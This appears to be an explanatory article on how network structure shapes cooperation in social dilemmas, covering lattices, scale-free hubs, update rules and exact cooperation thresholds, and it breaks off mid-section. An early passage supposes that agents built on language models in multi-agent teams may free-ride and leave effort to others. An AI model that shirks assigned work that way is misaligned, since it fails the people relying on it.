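# How network structure affects the spread of cooperation among people and AI agents

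## Games, networks and imitation

In the study of games and evolution, cooperating means accepting a loss to give someone else a larger benefit, and defecting means taking such benefits without providing any. Players face a social dilemma when their individual incentives lead to an outcome that is worse for everyone than mutual cooperation. Since the early 1990s, biologists, physicists and economists have studied how these dilemmas turn out when each member of a population interacts with only a few partners, as people do with neighbours, colleagues and friends. These interactions form a network, and its shape can determine whether cooperation spreads or dies out.

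Software developers now build teams of agents that run on large language models and pass tasks and information to one another. Whoever sets up a team also decides which agents interact. Like people, these agents may leave the effort to others, so old results about networks now have a practical use in designing such teams.

### Four payoffs, three games

Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R, the reward. If both defect, each gets P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The ranking of these four payoffs determines the kind of game.

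In the prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. Defection gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, since T beats R and P beats S. But if both players defect, each gets P, which is less than the R each would get if both cooperated.

The snowdrift game swaps the last two payoffs, so that T > R > S > P. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, tell the story behind the name. Two drivers sit on opposite sides of a snowdrift. Getting home is worth b to each, and clearing the road costs c, which they split if both dig. Each would like the other to do it, but a driver with an idle partner does better to dig alone than to stay stuck. The best choice is therefore the opposite of the other player's. (If digging costs more than getting home is worth, though less than twice as much, digging alone no longer pays and the story becomes a prisoner's dilemma.)

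In the stag hunt, R > T > P > S, and the best choice is to do the same as the other player. Two hunters together can catch a stag, and either can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag without a partner catches nothing. Players gain nothing by exploiting a cooperator, so the only risk of cooperating is that the partner will not.

The donation game is the simplest form of the prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator pays a cost c to give their partner a benefit b, where b is larger than c. The ratio b/c is called the benefit-to-cost ratio. If b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators each receive 3 and pay 1, for a net payoff of 2.

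| Game | R | S | T | P | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game, b = 3, c = 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 | defect | defect |
| Snowdrift game, b = 3, c = 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | defect | cooperate |
| Stag hunt, an example | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 | cooperate | defect |

### When everyone can meet everyone

In a well-mixed population, everyone is equally likely to interact with everyone else. If a share x of a large population cooperates in the donation game above, a cooperator earns 3x − 1 on average and a defector earns 3x, so defectors always earn 1 more, which is the cost of cooperating. For example, when nine in ten people cooperate, cooperators earn 1.7 and defectors earn 2.7. When one in ten cooperates, they earn −0.7 and 0.3.

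If players occasionally compare earnings with a random other player and copy anyone who earns more, with a probability proportional to the difference, the share of cooperators, x, changes at the rate −c·x(1 − x), in suitable units of time. This rate is negative whenever both types are present. It does not depend on the benefit b, because cooperators and defectors receive it equally, so even a benefit of 300 would not slow the decline. Average earnings, which are 2x, fall from 2 towards 0 even though players only copy those who earn more. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) state in *Evolutionary game theory* that any positive initial share of defectors leads to a population made up entirely of defectors.

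The other two games end differently under the same rule. In the snowdrift game of the table, cooperators earn 2 + 0.5x and defectors earn 3x, so they earn the same at x = 0.8. If either type falls below its share at that point, it earns more than the other and recovers, so the population settles at four cooperators in five. In the stag hunt example, everyone comes to cooperate if the share of cooperators starts above a tipping point of one half, and nobody does if it starts below. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) takes the well-mixed population as the reference point for any analysis of structure, and saying that a network helps or harms cooperation means comparing it with these outcomes.

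### The parts of a network

An agent's degree is the number of partners it has. A network is regular if all agents have the same degree and heterogeneous if their degrees differ widely. A hub is an agent with far more partners than most others. The well-mixed population is a network in which every agent is linked to every other.

Clustering is the tendency of an agent's partners to be partners of one another. The usual measure is the share of pairs of an agent's partners that are linked to each other. In a ring where each agent is linked to the two nearest agents on either side, an agent's four partners form six possible pairs, three of which are linked, so clustering is one half. On a square lattice, a grid like a chessboard, clustering depends on which squares count as neighbours. If only the four squares up, down, left and right count, none of an agent's neighbours are neighbours of each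 other, so clustering is zero. If the four diagonal squares also count, 12 of the 28 possible pairs are linked.

Distant members of a lattice are many steps apart, which is true of few societies. The typical distance between agents is on the order of 100 links in a square lattice of 10,000 agents, but about seven in a random network of the same size with four links per agent. A small-world network combines short distances with high clustering. Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz produced one in 1998 by taking a ring like the one above and moving the ends of a few links to agents chosen at random. Szabó and Fáth report that moving just over 1% of the links is enough to shorten distances while preserving most of the clustering.

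In a scale-free network, the number of agents with degree z falls off as a power of z, typically with an exponent between 2 and 3. With an exponent of 3, doubling the degree divides the number of agents by eight. A few hubs still hold many of the links, which in some simulations raises cooperation far above its level on lattices. Such networks arise when newcomers prefer to link to agents who already have many links.

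### Copying and calculating

The network determines who interacts with whom, and agents revise their strategies according to an update rule. Under "imitate the best", each player adopts the strategy of whoever earned the most in total among itself and its neighbours. Under proportional imitation, the rule used above for the well-mixed population, each player looks at one random neighbour and, if that neighbour earned more, copies it with a probability that increases with the difference in earnings. In noisier versions, players sometimes copy a neighbour who earned less. Modellers must also choose whether all players revise at once or one at a time.

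Other models assume best response, in which a player looks at what its neighbours are doing and chooses the strategy that would earn it the most. It needs to know the payoffs and its own options, whereas an imitator needs only to see who did well and what they did. In the donation game, a player with k partners earns k times c more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever its partners do and whatever the structure of the network. Best responders therefore defect everywhere. Imitators may not, because a cooperator with cooperative neighbours can earn a high payoff, and a defector that sees this will copy the strategy even though it does not gain the same neighbours. Roca and colleagues tested best response on random, regular and scale-free networks across all the games above and found that it largely removed the effect of structure, with the one notable exception of the stag hunt on lattices.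 Much of what follows about networks therefore depends on players copying each other, and experiments are needed to show whether real players copy or calculate.

### A block of nine cooperators

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May placed players on a square lattice, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours. They set R = 1 and S = P = 0, and varied only T, between 1 and 2. After each round, all players updated at once, each copying whoever had the highest total payoff among its neighbours and itself. Cooperation survived even though the model included no memory, reputation or punishment.

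In *Spatial Games*, Nowak (2006) works through small cases in which each player has eight neighbours. A lone cooperator among defectors earns nothing while its neighbours earn T each, so it disappears in one step. A three-by-three block of cooperators does better. The grid below shows the earnings of the nine cooperators, in the middle, and of the defectors directly around them.

```
 T    2T    3T    2T    T
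2T     3     5     3   2T
3T     5     8     5   3T
2T     3     5     3   2T
 T    2T    3T    2T    T
```

The boundary moves as each player copies the highest earner in its neighbourhood. Halfway along a side of a block of cooperators, a defector touches three cooperators and earns 3T, while the cooperator opposite has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5. The defectors along the side therefore switch to cooperating if T is below 5/3. A defector just outside a corner sees a cooperator earning 3 and other defectors earning 2T, so it switches only if T is below 3/2.

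With T = 1.4 the block therefore grows into a full square of 25. With T = 1.6 it grows along the sides but not at the corners, which gives 21 cooperators in a rough cross. With T = 1.7 it does not grow, but it does not shrink either, because every other cooperator in the block is a neighbour of the central player, who earns 8, more than any defector. The block disappears only when T is above 8/3.

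This is network reciprocity, the advantage cooperators gain when the network lets them interact mostly with one another. Defectors on the boundary can exploit only the few cooperators next to them. The switch also shows that copying can go against a player's own interest. At T = 1.4, the defector in the middle of a side earned 4.2 by defecting and would have earned 3 if it alone had switched to cooperation.

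From random starting positions on a lattice of 100 by 100, Nowak found mostly cooperators for values of T from 1.10 to 1.55, with lines of defectors running between them. At 1.65 clusters of cooperators kept growing, colliding and breaking up, and their share hovered around 30%. At 1.70 a few frozen clusters remained among defectors. (Many of the 1992 runs also let each player play against itself. This favours cooperators, and as Szabó and Fáth note it lets a straight front of cooperators advance up to T = 2 instead of 5/3.)

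The payoffs favour cooperation somewhat. With S = P = 0, a cooperator earns no less against a defector than another defector would, which makes this the mildest possible prisoner's dilemma. In the donation game, a cooperator gives up c for each of its eight neighbours, so on a straight front it earns 5b − 8c against the defector's 3b. With b = 3 and c = 1 that is 7 against 9, and the block of nine survives but does not grow. The front advances only if b/c is above 4. EvoLudo, a set of online simulations of such games, gives T < S + 5/3 as the rough general limit for the survival of clusters under deterministic updating (with R = 1 and P = 0), which in the donation game is also b/c > 4. The update rule matters even more. When Roca and colleagues replaced "imitate the best" with proportional imitation, the lattice made a difference in only a narrow range of prisoner's dilemmas.

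### The same lattice in the snowdrift game

In 2004 Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli found that placing the snowdrift game on a lattice often reduced cooperation. Most follow-up studies over the previous decade had supported the idea that spatial structure favours cooperation. The snowdrift game had seemed likely to fit that pattern, since cooperators persist in it even without a network.

With R = 1, P = 0 and S = 2 − T, and T again between 1 and 2, the share of cooperators in a well-mixed population is exactly 2 − T. On the lattice, the share was somewhat higher for low T and lower for medium and high T. In the simulations of Roca and colleagues, with eight neighbours and proportional imitation, the lattice stops helping cooperation and starts reducing it at about T = 1.15. The drivers with b = 3 and c = 1 have T = 1.2 on this scale, slightly above that threshold.

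Clusters of cooperators have opposite effects in the snowdrift game and the stag hunt. In both games, a cluster keeps the local share of cooperators high. In the snowdrift game, defecting earns more than cooperating when that share is above the balance point, so players on the cluster's edge switch to defection and the cluster stops growing. In the stag hunt, cooperating earns more when the share is above the tipping point, so nearby defectors switch to cooperation.

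Hauert and Doebeli attributed the contrast between their 2004 result and Nowak and May's 1992 result to the payoffs of the game. Roca and colleagues disagree, and their evidence is strong. The two studies also used different update rules, with Nowak and May using "imitate the best" and Hauert and Doebeli using proportional imitation. Under "imitate the best", the lattice helps cooperation in the snowdrift game too, up to about T = 1.7. The 2004 finding holds for proportional imitation, but neither study supports a general claim about how lattices affect cooperation.

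### Starting, spreading and surviving

To ask whether a network "helps cooperation" is to run together three questions that can have different answers.

On Nowak's lattice, a single cooperator never spreads, but a square of four cooperators expands if T is below 3/2 and vanishes if T is above 3/2. Whether cooperation can start therefore depends on whether the first cooperators are next to each other.

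A strategy reaches fixation when it takes over the whole population, but it can survive while falling far short of that. At T = 1.7, the block of nine cooperators lasts indefinitely but never grows. Even at T = 1.1, where most of the lattice cooperates, isolated defectors and lines of defectors persist.

Cooperation is robust if it survives small changes in who takes part, how they behave or how they are linked, and brittle if it collapses. For example, a single defector placed in a lattice of cooperators earns T from each of its eight neighbours and converts them all. The nine defectors shrink back to one in the next round if T is below 6/5, stay at nine if T is between 7/5 and 8/5, and keep spreading if T is above 8/5.

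Changing when players revise their strategies can also disrupt cooperation. When Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance let players revise one at a time instead of all at once, cooperation disappeared in the game they studied. Roca and colleagues repeated the comparison over the whole range of games. Timing made almost no difference under proportional imitation, but under "imitate the best" it mattered in one region of mostly snowdrift games, including the one Huberman and Glance studied. Szabó and Fáth compared simultaneous "imitate the best" with one-at-a-time revision in which copying was also slightly noisy. In the second version, the straight fronts along which cooperators had advanced became ragged, which favours defectors, and cooperation collapsed at a lower temptation to defect.

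## Simulated players on scale-free networks

Every player on a lattice has the same number of partners, but in real social networks most people have a few contacts and some have a great many. In 2005 Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco simulated the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game on scale-free networks, and most players came to cooperate over nearly the whole range of payoffs. Their paper, *Scale-free networks provide a unifying framework for the emergence of cooperation*, prompted many follow-up studies, which have narrowed down the conditions under which hubs, the players with many partners, help cooperation.

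### Ten thousand players

Santos and Pacheco built their networks by preferential attachment, a rule from a 1999 model by Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert. Each new player formed two links to existing players, and an existing player's chance of receiving a link was proportional to its degree, the number of links it already had. The finished networks had 10,000 players and an average degree of 4.

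The prisoner's dilemma used Nowak and May's payoffs, with R = 1, S = P = 0 and T between 1 and 2. In each generation, every player played once with each partner and added up its payoffs. Players then updated their strategies by proportional imitation, adapted to their different numbers of partners. Each player x picked a partner y at random and, if y's total P_y was higher than its own total P_x, copied y's strategy with probability (P_y − P_x) / (k·(T − S)), where k is the larger of the two players' numbers of partners.

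Half the players, chosen at random, started as cooperators. In the long run, more than 80% cooperated, except at high values of T. On a regular network where each player has four partners, cooperation under the same rule falls very low as T rises. Cooperators also dominated the snowdrift game, in which a lattice often reduces cooperation under proportional imitation.

Santos and Pacheco used three controls to test which features of the network mattered. They first swapped the ends of random pairs of links, which changed who was linked to whom but kept every player's degree the same. They also grew networks in which newcomers chose partners regardless of popularity, so the largest hubs never formed. Finally, they removed the direct links between hubs. Cooperation fell each time. The higher level of cooperation therefore depended on both the hubs and the links between them. Preferential attachment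 tends to produce such links because the oldest players collect the most partners and are often partners of one another.

### Three dilemmas

Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, extended the simulations to the stag hunt and to prisoner's dilemmas with a negative S. They kept R = 1 and P = 0 and varied T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1. For each pair of values, they ran 100 simulations of 10,000 generations, then averaged the results over another 1,000 generations.

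Even moderate differences in degree raised cooperation in all three games, compared with a well-mixed population, and scale-free networks raised it further. On scale-free networks with shuffled links, cooperators dominated the snowdrift game at every T and survived over a wider range of stag hunt payoffs. Without shuffling, defectors disappeared from the snowdrift game, and cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma survived at more negative values of S. The results held for populations from 100 to 100,000 players. They also held when players revised their strategies one at a time, a change that can destroy cooperation on lattices.

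A negative S remained the main threat to cooperation, and S is always negative in the donation game. For example, with b = 3 and c = 1, dividing all payoffs by 2 gives R = 1, T = 1.5 and S = −0.5. The 2005 simulations, like those of Nowak and May, used a milder game in which S was not negative.

With these payoffs, differences in degree can change which player earns more. Suppose a cooperator and a defector each have eight partners, four of whom defect. The cooperator earns 4 − 2 = 2 and the defector earns 6. If the cooperator instead has 20 partners, four of whom defect, it earns 16 − 2 = 14. The number of partners therefore affects such a comparison in a scale-free network, whereas in a regular network only the game's payoffs do.

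### Two linked hubs

More partners also mean more people to exploit, so a defecting hub should benefit as well. It does, but only for a short time.

In a simple example, two linked hubs each have 20 leaves, which are partners with no other links. One hub cooperates, the other defects, and half the leaves of each cooperate. With T = 1.5, R = 1 and S = P = 0, the cooperating hub earns 10 from its ten cooperating leaves. The defecting hub earns 16.5, with 15 from its ten cooperating leaves and 1.5 from the other hub.

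The leaves then revise, and each can copy only its own hub. With 21 partners per hub, the probability of copying is the difference in earnings divided by 31.5. A cooperating leaf of the defecting hub has earned nothing, so it switches with probability 16.5/31.5, or 52%. A defecting leaf of the cooperating hub has earned 1.5 and switches with probability 8.5/31.5, or 27%. After one generation the defecting hub has about five cooperating leaves left and earns 8.6 on average, while the cooperating hub has nearly 13 and earns 12.7. (The chance that the cooperating hub copies its rival in that first generation is only about 1%, since it must first pick that hub from among its 21 partners.)

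Once every leaf has copied its hub, the cooperating hub earns 20 and the defecting hub 1.5. The defecting hub compares itself with the cooperating hub once every 21 generations on average and then copies it with probability 59%, so it takes about 36 generations on average to switch. Without a link between the hubs, it could compare itself only with its own leaves, which earn nothing, and would never switch.

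One link between hubs may still not be enough. A hub that starts cooperating after all its leaves have turned to defection earns 1, from the other hub, while each leaf earns 1.5 by exploiting it. The leaves therefore keep defecting, and eventually the hub copies one of them. If the hub is linked to two cooperating hubs, it earns 2 and its leaves begin to switch to cooperation. This helps to explain why cooperation fell when Santos and Pacheco removed links between hubs.

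*Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* (Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos, 2009) worked out the general conditions for two such hubs. A cooperating hub converts defecting leaves more easily than it does a defecting hub, so cooperation usually spreads to leaves first and other hubs later.

Larger simulations show the same pattern. *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies* (Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues, 2007) ran the 2005 model with 4,000 players and identified those who always cooperated after a long initial period. On scale-free networks, these players always formed one connected cluster that included the hubs. On random networks, where the number of partners per player varies much less, they usually formed several clusters, and more of them had partners who sometimes defected. As T rose, the single cluster gradually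 lost members from its outer edge, whereas permanent cooperation on random networks collapsed abruptly.

### Totals and averages

In all these simulations, players compare total earnings. A hub plays more games than a leaf, so it can earn more in total while earning less per game. The following table shows the two hubs after every leaf has copied its own hub. The last column shows what a leaf of the cooperating hub would earn by defecting.

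| What players compare | Cooperating hub | Defecting hub | Leaf that switches to defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | 20 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average payoff per game | 0.95 | 0.07 | 1.5 |
| Total payoff, with a fee of 1 per game | −1 | −19.5 | 0.5 |

When payoffs are averaged over a player's partners, the cooperating hub earns less than a defecting leaf beside it and may copy that leaf. Adding cooperating partners does not change this, because a cooperator's average in this game never exceeds 1, while the defecting leaf earns T, which is more than 1.

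In *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, Wu, Xu and Wang (2005) tested averaged payoffs under three update rules, on networks like those of Santos and Pacheco, again with 10,000 players and an average degree of 4. When players copied their most successful neighbour, cooperators survived at every T but were few over much of the range. Under Santos and Pacheco's 2005 rule, with averages in place of totals, hardly any cooperators remained above T = 1.4. Under the third rule, players sometimes copied a neighbour who had earned less. Cooperators then died out above a certain T, which was lower when copying was noisier. Under each rule, results on regular networks were broadly similar to those on scale-free networks.

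Wu and colleagues concluded that cooperation depends strongly on the update rule and that scale-free structure may not be decisive. In their most informative test, they kept the 2005 rule but went back to total payoffs, and cooperation again dominated the whole range. Switching from total to average payoffs was therefore enough on its own to remove the effect.

Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures*, point out that averaging payoffs also makes players in different positions play different games. A leaf with one partner gains or loses the full payoff of its only game, while a hub with 20 partners gains or loses a twentieth of the payoff of each game. If payoffs are totalled instead, everyone plays the same game, but some play it more often. The choice makes no such difference on a regular network, where everyone has the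 same number of partners.

Neither total nor average payoffs are the correct comparison in general. A trader who envies a competitor's income compares totals, while an investor who looks at returns compares averages. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014) examines how cooperation spreads from a few initial cooperators. It finds that as the average number of links per player rises, cooperation falls when players compare totals and rises when they compare averages, so the gap between the two narrows. Hubs do most to spread cooperation when players compare totals, and players with few partners matter much more when they compare averages.

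### Which features matter without the hubs' bonus

Iyer and Killingback (2016), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, removed the hubs' advantage in a different way. Before a player decides whether to copy a neighbour, the player and the neighbour each play one game with a randomly chosen partner of their own, and only these two payoffs are compared. Having many partners therefore doesn't raise a hub's payoff. They simulated 10,000 players in the donation game, the snowdrift game and a coordination game similar to the stag hunt.

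Average degree (k), the average number of partners per player, mattered most. In the donation game, cooperation prevailed roughly when the ratio of benefit to cost (b/c) was above k − 1. With four partners per player, the benefit must be about three times the cost. The rule also held reasonably well on real networks. A network of physicists who had coauthored papers, with an average degree of 5.3, requires a ratio of about 4.3. A network of Facebook users in New Orleans, with an average degree of 47.5, requires about 46.5.

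Clustering made almost no difference to cooperation, which is surprising because tightly knit groups seem like good places for cooperators to meet. Iyer and Killingback suggest that a network with many links within groups has fewer between groups, which keeps clusters of cooperators from growing large. Cooperation increased when players tended to link to others of similar degree.

Differences in degree lowered cooperation somewhat. In all three games, regular networks had the most cooperation and scale-free networks the least, the reverse of the 2005 ranking. Iyer and Killingback argue that a hub has too many partners for most of them to share its strategy. In their model, players with few partners sustain cooperation, but many of them are connected to an uncooperative hub. The comparison supports the view that hubs help cooperation mainly because they collect more payoffs, and that without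 this advantage, a network with unequal degrees can have slightly less cooperation than a regular one.

### The cost of having partners

Total payoffs favour hubs only if games usually give positive payoffs. When S = P = 0, no game gives a negative payoff, so an extra partner never lowers a player's total. In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* (2007), Naoki Masuda subtracted a participation cost, h, from each player's payoff in every game, whatever the player's strategy. This cost can represent the effort of keeping up a contact.

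The fee does not change the choice between cooperating and defecting, since a player pays h either way. It has no effect on a regular network, because every player pays the same total, but on a scale-free network hubs pay the most. In the two-hub example, the cooperating hub starts with a payoff of 10 − 21h, and one of its defecting leaves starts with 1.5 − h. Once h is above 0.425, the leaf earns more than the hub and no longer copies it.

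Masuda simulated 5,000 players with an average degree of 8 and found three ranges:

- Below h = 0.24, earnings rose with the number of partners, and cooperation spread from hubs as in the earlier work.
- From 0.24 to about 2, earnings fell with the number of partners and hubs began to copy others. At h = 0.3, scale-free networks had more cooperators than regular ones only up to T = 1.4. At h = 0.6 the limit was T = 1.1, and at h = 1 the advantage was gone.
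- Above about 2, players with few partners led and hubs followed. Some players kept their initial strategy for more than 300,000 generations, so about half the population was still cooperating after 5,000 generations, whatever the value of T. Masuda regards this as a slow transition that would eventually leave fewer cooperators.

A fee of 0.24 is about a quarter of what a player earns from mutual cooperation. The objection is serious because such a modest fee removes the hubs' advantage, and because the zero point of the payoffs had seemed not to matter. In a well-mixed population, adding the same amount to every payoff changes nothing. Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci (2006), in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*, had also noted that such shifts change results based on total payoffs but not those based on averages, though they added that averaging may artificially weaken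 the effect of hubs.

### Sharing one contribution among all partners

In the standard model, cooperators contribute anew in every game, so hubs give up more to cooperate because they play more games. Pacheco and colleagues studied what happens when each cooperator instead has a fixed amount to give and divides it equally among its games. Each partner's benefit then depends on how much the cooperator gives that partner.

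In the game, cooperators pay into a pot, a factor F between 1 and 2 multiplies the contents, and the two players split the result equally. With F = 1.5 and a contribution of 1, a cooperator gives its partner 0.75 at a net cost of 0.25, which makes this a donation game with a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 3.

In the standard version, when half the leaves of each of the two hubs cooperate, the cooperating hub earns 2.25 and the defecting hub earns 8.25. If the hub and the leaves each divide a total contribution of 1, the cooperating hub earns 7.25 and the defecting hub 7.54. The defecting hub's early lead almost disappears because the cooperating hub contributes a total of 1 instead of 21.

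In simulations with 1,000 players, dividing the contribution greatly increased cooperation on scale-free networks but made no real difference on regular networks. At F = 1.8, cooperation hardly survived above an average degree of 10 in the standard version, but it survived up to roughly 40 in the divided version. Pacheco and colleagues compare the hubs to celebrities at a charity event, whose example leads many people to give even if the celebrities' own gifts are small.

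The comparison also shows that cooperation can be widespread by the model's count while the hub gains at its leaves' expense. In the example, the hub gives each leaf a twenty-first of what the leaf contributes. When everyone around the hub cooperates, each leaf loses 0.21, whereas it would earn zero if both it and the hub defected. The result answers the objection about costs only where people copy the act of giving and ignore the amount. It does not remove Masuda's fee, which defectors pay too.

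### How closely hubs should be linked

Nath, Sinha and Roy (2021) found in *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation* that too many links between hubs hinder cooperation, whereas the 2005 controls had suggested that such links help. They used Santos and Pacheco's payoffs and copying rule, with 1,024 players and an average degree of 4. They swapped the ends of links to produce many networks in which each player kept its degree but the number of links between hubs varied.

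Nath and colleagues measured how strongly hubs were linked to other hubs. They multiplied the degrees at the two ends of each link, added up the products and divided by the highest total possible for those degrees, so a value near 1 means that hubs are linked to each other as much as possible. When the temptation to defect was higher, cooperation was high only in a narrow band of values around 0.35 to 0.45. At values near 1, cooperation was minimal and most hubs defected, although the number of hubs was the same. They explain that a defecting hub can directly convert a cooperating hub if the two are linked.

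Wu, Li and colleagues (2013), in *The different cooperative behaviors on a kind of scale-free networks*, also held degrees fixed and found that direct links among high-degree players were crucial. *Restricted connections among distinguished players support cooperation* (2008) offers a way to reconcile the results. In its model, some players on a lattice have more influence than others, and temporary links connect these influential players. Occasional links sustained cooperation at every temptation up to T = 2. Frequent links did no harm when the temptation was low but eliminated cooperation when it was high.

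The two-hub example suggests the same conclusion. A link between hubs lets the more successful strategy spread between them, and in the first generation that strategy is defection. With few links, each cooperating hub has time to win over its leaves before it meets a defecting hub, but with many links, early defectors can convert other hubs before losing their own leaves. The 2005 and 2021 results are compatible if preferential attachment produces an intermediate number of links, and they show that connecting hubs as densely as possible is not the best way to promote cooperation.

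Links can also differ in strength. In models where players copy neighbours with some randomness, differences in how many neighbours players have usually hinder cooperation. *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* (2025) found that strengthening ties between players with few neighbours and weakening those between hubs reversed this effect, so that heterogeneous networks supported cooperation better than homogeneous ones. The study tested this arrangement on 30,000 random networks and 13 real ones.

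### A tipping point for the whole population

The averages in these studies can hide very different outcomes. In *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012) ran 20 million simulations with 1,000 players, an average degree of 4 and total payoffs. At each step, they recorded whether the number of cooperators was more likely to rise or fall, and they used this to measure how the tendency varied with the level of cooperation.

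On regular networks, cooperation tended to rise when cooperators were fairly few and fall when they were many, so cooperators and defectors coexisted as in a snowdrift game. On scale-free networks, it tended to fall when the share of cooperators was below a certain threshold and rise when the share was above it, as in a stag hunt. Individual players still faced a prisoner's dilemma on both kinds of network and could gain by defecting, but the population on a scale-free network behaved as if it had a coordination problem with a tipping point.

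The tipping point exists because cooperators must first take over hubs. Isolated cooperators lose, and a small group is unlikely to occupy the hubs. Once cooperators hold the hubs, others copy them and cooperation can spread to everyone. The tipping point is high while cooperators are scattered at random and falls as they gather around hubs. Pinheiro and colleagues show two runs with the same payoffs, equivalent to a donation game with b/c = 5, both starting with 50% cooperators. In one, the share of cooperators stayed high long enough for the tipping point to drop below it, and everyone ended up cooperating. In the other, the share stayed too low, and everyone ended up defecting.

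An average of 50% cooperation on such networks can therefore mean that half the runs end in full cooperation and half in none. Most of the simulations described here also begin with half the players cooperating, so every hub has an even chance of starting as a cooperator. Pacheco and colleagues found a tipping point in the standard game as well. It fell below 1% of the population when cooperators divided a fixed contribution, so cooperation could spread from a very small share of cooperators.

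Cooperation on scale-free networks is hard to start, but once past the tipping point, it spreads quickly and then resists most disturbances. A defecting leaf beside a successful cooperating hub soon copies the hub, so mistakes by ordinary players tend to disappear. Mistakes by hubs are more dangerous. When Tomassini and colleagues switched the strategies of hubs in a cooperative population, many runs did not recover within the simulated time.

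This resistance also requires hubs to keep a profitable strategy when their partners use a different one. *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (2026) adds conformity, so that players respond to their neighbours' behaviour as well as to payoffs. In its simulations, the hubs' payoff advantage became fragile. Strong conformity raised cooperation on scale-free networks under conditions that usually hinder it and lowered it under conditions that usually favour it. This effect did not appear on regular networks. *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation* (2026) varies how much weight players give to their own information when they revise their strategies. In one example, two hubs were connected through their leaves. As the hubs gave more weight to their own information, with the average weight across all players held fixed, cooperation first fell and then rose.

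## The exact cooperation threshold of a network

Simulations show how cooperation fares under the payoffs chosen for them. Researchers have also calculated how large b/c, the ratio of benefit to cost, must be before a network favours cooperation. In 2006, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues gave a short answer in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*: b/c must exceed k, the number of partners each agent has. A decade later, mathematicians found a formula for the threshold of any network, provided payoffs only slightly influence who copies whom.

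### One cooperator among defectors

Agents play the donation game with all their neighbours. At each step, one agent, chosen at random, replaces its strategy with a neighbour's. The higher a neighbour's payoff, the more likely the agent is to copy it. The agent's own payoff has no effect on the choice. Biologists call this death-birth updating because in their version the agent dies and a neighbour's offspring replaces it.

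Each neighbour's weight in this choice is 1 plus a small multiple, δ, of its payoff. Weak selection means δ is close to zero, so the game is one minor influence among many. If δ = 0.01 and an agent is choosing between a neighbour that earned 5 and one that earned nothing, it copies the higher earner 51% of the time.

With this kind of random copying, one strategy always takes over eventually. Suppose a single cooperator appears at a random position among defectors in a population of N. If payoffs had no influence, its strategy would take over with probability 1/N, or 1% among 100 agents. Selection favours cooperation if the actual probability is above 1/N, even though nearly all lone cooperators still disappear.

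The rule b/c > k follows from comparing a cooperator and a defector that are both neighbours of the revising agent. Both receive the same benefit from the revising agent, so any difference in the benefits they receive comes from their other k − 1 partners. Since strategies spread between neighbours, cooperators tend to be next to cooperators, and Ohtsuki and colleagues calculated that the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperator among those partners than the defector has. This gives it an extra benefit of b, while cooperating with all k of its partners costs it kc. The cooperator therefore does better than the defector if b > kc.

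The calculation includes how often neighbours share a strategy but leaves out larger patterns, and it assumes that N is much larger than k. In simulations with 100 and 500 agents, and a million runs per setting, the rule worked well on rings, lattices and random networks. It was somewhat less accurate on scale-free networks, where k is the average degree. Ohtsuki and colleagues suggested testing the rule on people, which experimenters later did.

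The threshold depends on how agents update their strategies. If an agent can either keep its strategy or copy a neighbour's, with probability proportional to payoff, b/c must exceed k + 2. Under birth-death updating, an agent is chosen from the whole population according to its payoff, and a random neighbour adopts its strategy. Selection then never favours cooperation on a regular network. The competition at the boundary is now between a cooperator and a defector who are neighbours. The cooperator still has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does, but the defector has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same benefit, while only the cooperator bears the cost c.

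### Small populations

For a regular network of N agents with k partners each, the exact threshold is (N − 2)/(N/k − 2). With 100 agents, it is about 4.3 for four partners each and 12.25 for ten. With 500 agents and ten partners each, it falls to about 10.4, close to the simple rule. If each agent is partnered with at least half the population, the denominator is zero or negative and no benefit is large enough. The extreme case is a well-mixed population, where every agent is partnered with every other.

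*Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (McAvoy and Allen, 2019) also gives the size of the effect. In a population of 100 agents with four partners each, where b = 5, c = 1, δ = 0.01 and each agent's payoff is averaged over its partners, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over rises from 1% to about 1.09%. A lone defector's chance of taking over a population of cooperators falls from 1% to about 0.91%. If new cooperators and defectors appear very rarely, the population spends about 54% of its time in full cooperation.

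On large regular networks, the threshold stays near k regardless of how many initial cooperators there are or how they are arranged, according to *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs* (2016).

### Tracing strategies back in time

Networks with unequal degrees had no exact solution until *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) solved the case of weak selection, where payoffs hardly affect which strategies agents copy. The method traces an agent's strategy back to the neighbour it came from, then to the neighbour that agent got it from, and so on. Under weak selection, this line of descent is a random walk in which each step goes to a random neighbour, chosen with probability proportional to the strength of the tie.

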